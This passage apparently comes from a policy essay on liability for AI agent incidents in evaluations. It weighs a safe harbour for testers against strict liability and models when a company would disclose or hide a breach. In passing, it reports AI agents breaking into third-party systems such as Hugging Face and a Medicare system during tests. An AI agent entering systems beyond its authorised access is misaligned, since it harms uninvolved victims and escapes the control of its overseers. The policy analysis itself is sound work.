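Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research done in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not stop a victim from suing. It is also limited to research into the security of the computer being accessed, and OpenAI's agents did not enter Hugging Face to improve its security.

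A safe harbour for AI evaluators would therefore need its own conditions. It could protect testers who follow agreed containment rules, stop the run promptly, tell victims at once and keep the evidence. AISI would probably not have qualified in July, despite its quick response to the alarm, because it had left internet access open.

Under strict liability, a tester would have to pay for the damage even if it had been careful. Courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The tester chooses to run the attack and can buy insurance, while the victim gets nothing from the test and may be unable to prove carelessness because the tester holds the records. Strict liability would also spare courts from having to decide what anyone meant the agent to do.

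The cost could be too much for a small evaluator such as Irregular, because a single worm could do more damage than the company is worth. Insurers also have little experience to base a price on. Some evaluators might give up the work, and developers would then test their own models with fewer outside checks. Making the developer pay for damage from any test of its model would reduce this problem, since leading developers have much more money. They would also have a stronger reason to check their contractors' networks.

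Legislators could adopt both a safe harbour, which can limit criminal punishment for evaluators, and strict liability, which compensates victims. This seems better than either alone, because a third party whose server an agent has entered needs the cleanup paid for whether or not the evaluator deserves criminal punishment.

### Would punishment keep incidents secret?

Suppose a company finds that its agent broke into a stranger's system and that nobody else has noticed. Reporting will cost it an amount R. Hiding the incident will cost C if somebody finds out, which has probability d. If the company cares only about money, it will report when

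R < d × C

If R is $1 million and outsiders discover one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding must be more than $10 million. The real chance of discovery, d, may be low, given Kwon's concession about the Medicare breach and the two Anthropic victims that noticed nothing. Punishment therefore discourages disclosure most when companies that report and companies that hide face the same penalty. HeadTopics reports that Australia is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which would lower R.

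None of the companies has faced a real threat of punishment, so the events of 2026 can't show how they would react to one. OpenAI and Anthropic published many of their incidents without a clear legal duty to do so. Google confirmed its own only after a newspaper report.

A company can also avoid discovering an incident by not searching its logs, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives it a reason to delay. The cost of searching is another reason. OpenAI said in October that its review of old runs was costing more than $500,000 a day. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would pay for less than two days of that work.

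Lawmakers could instead require developers to review every run within a fixed time. If OpenAI had been required to review the Medicare run within 30 days and report any breach within another 72 hours, Services Australia would have learned of the breach by 22 July, seven weeks earlier than it did.
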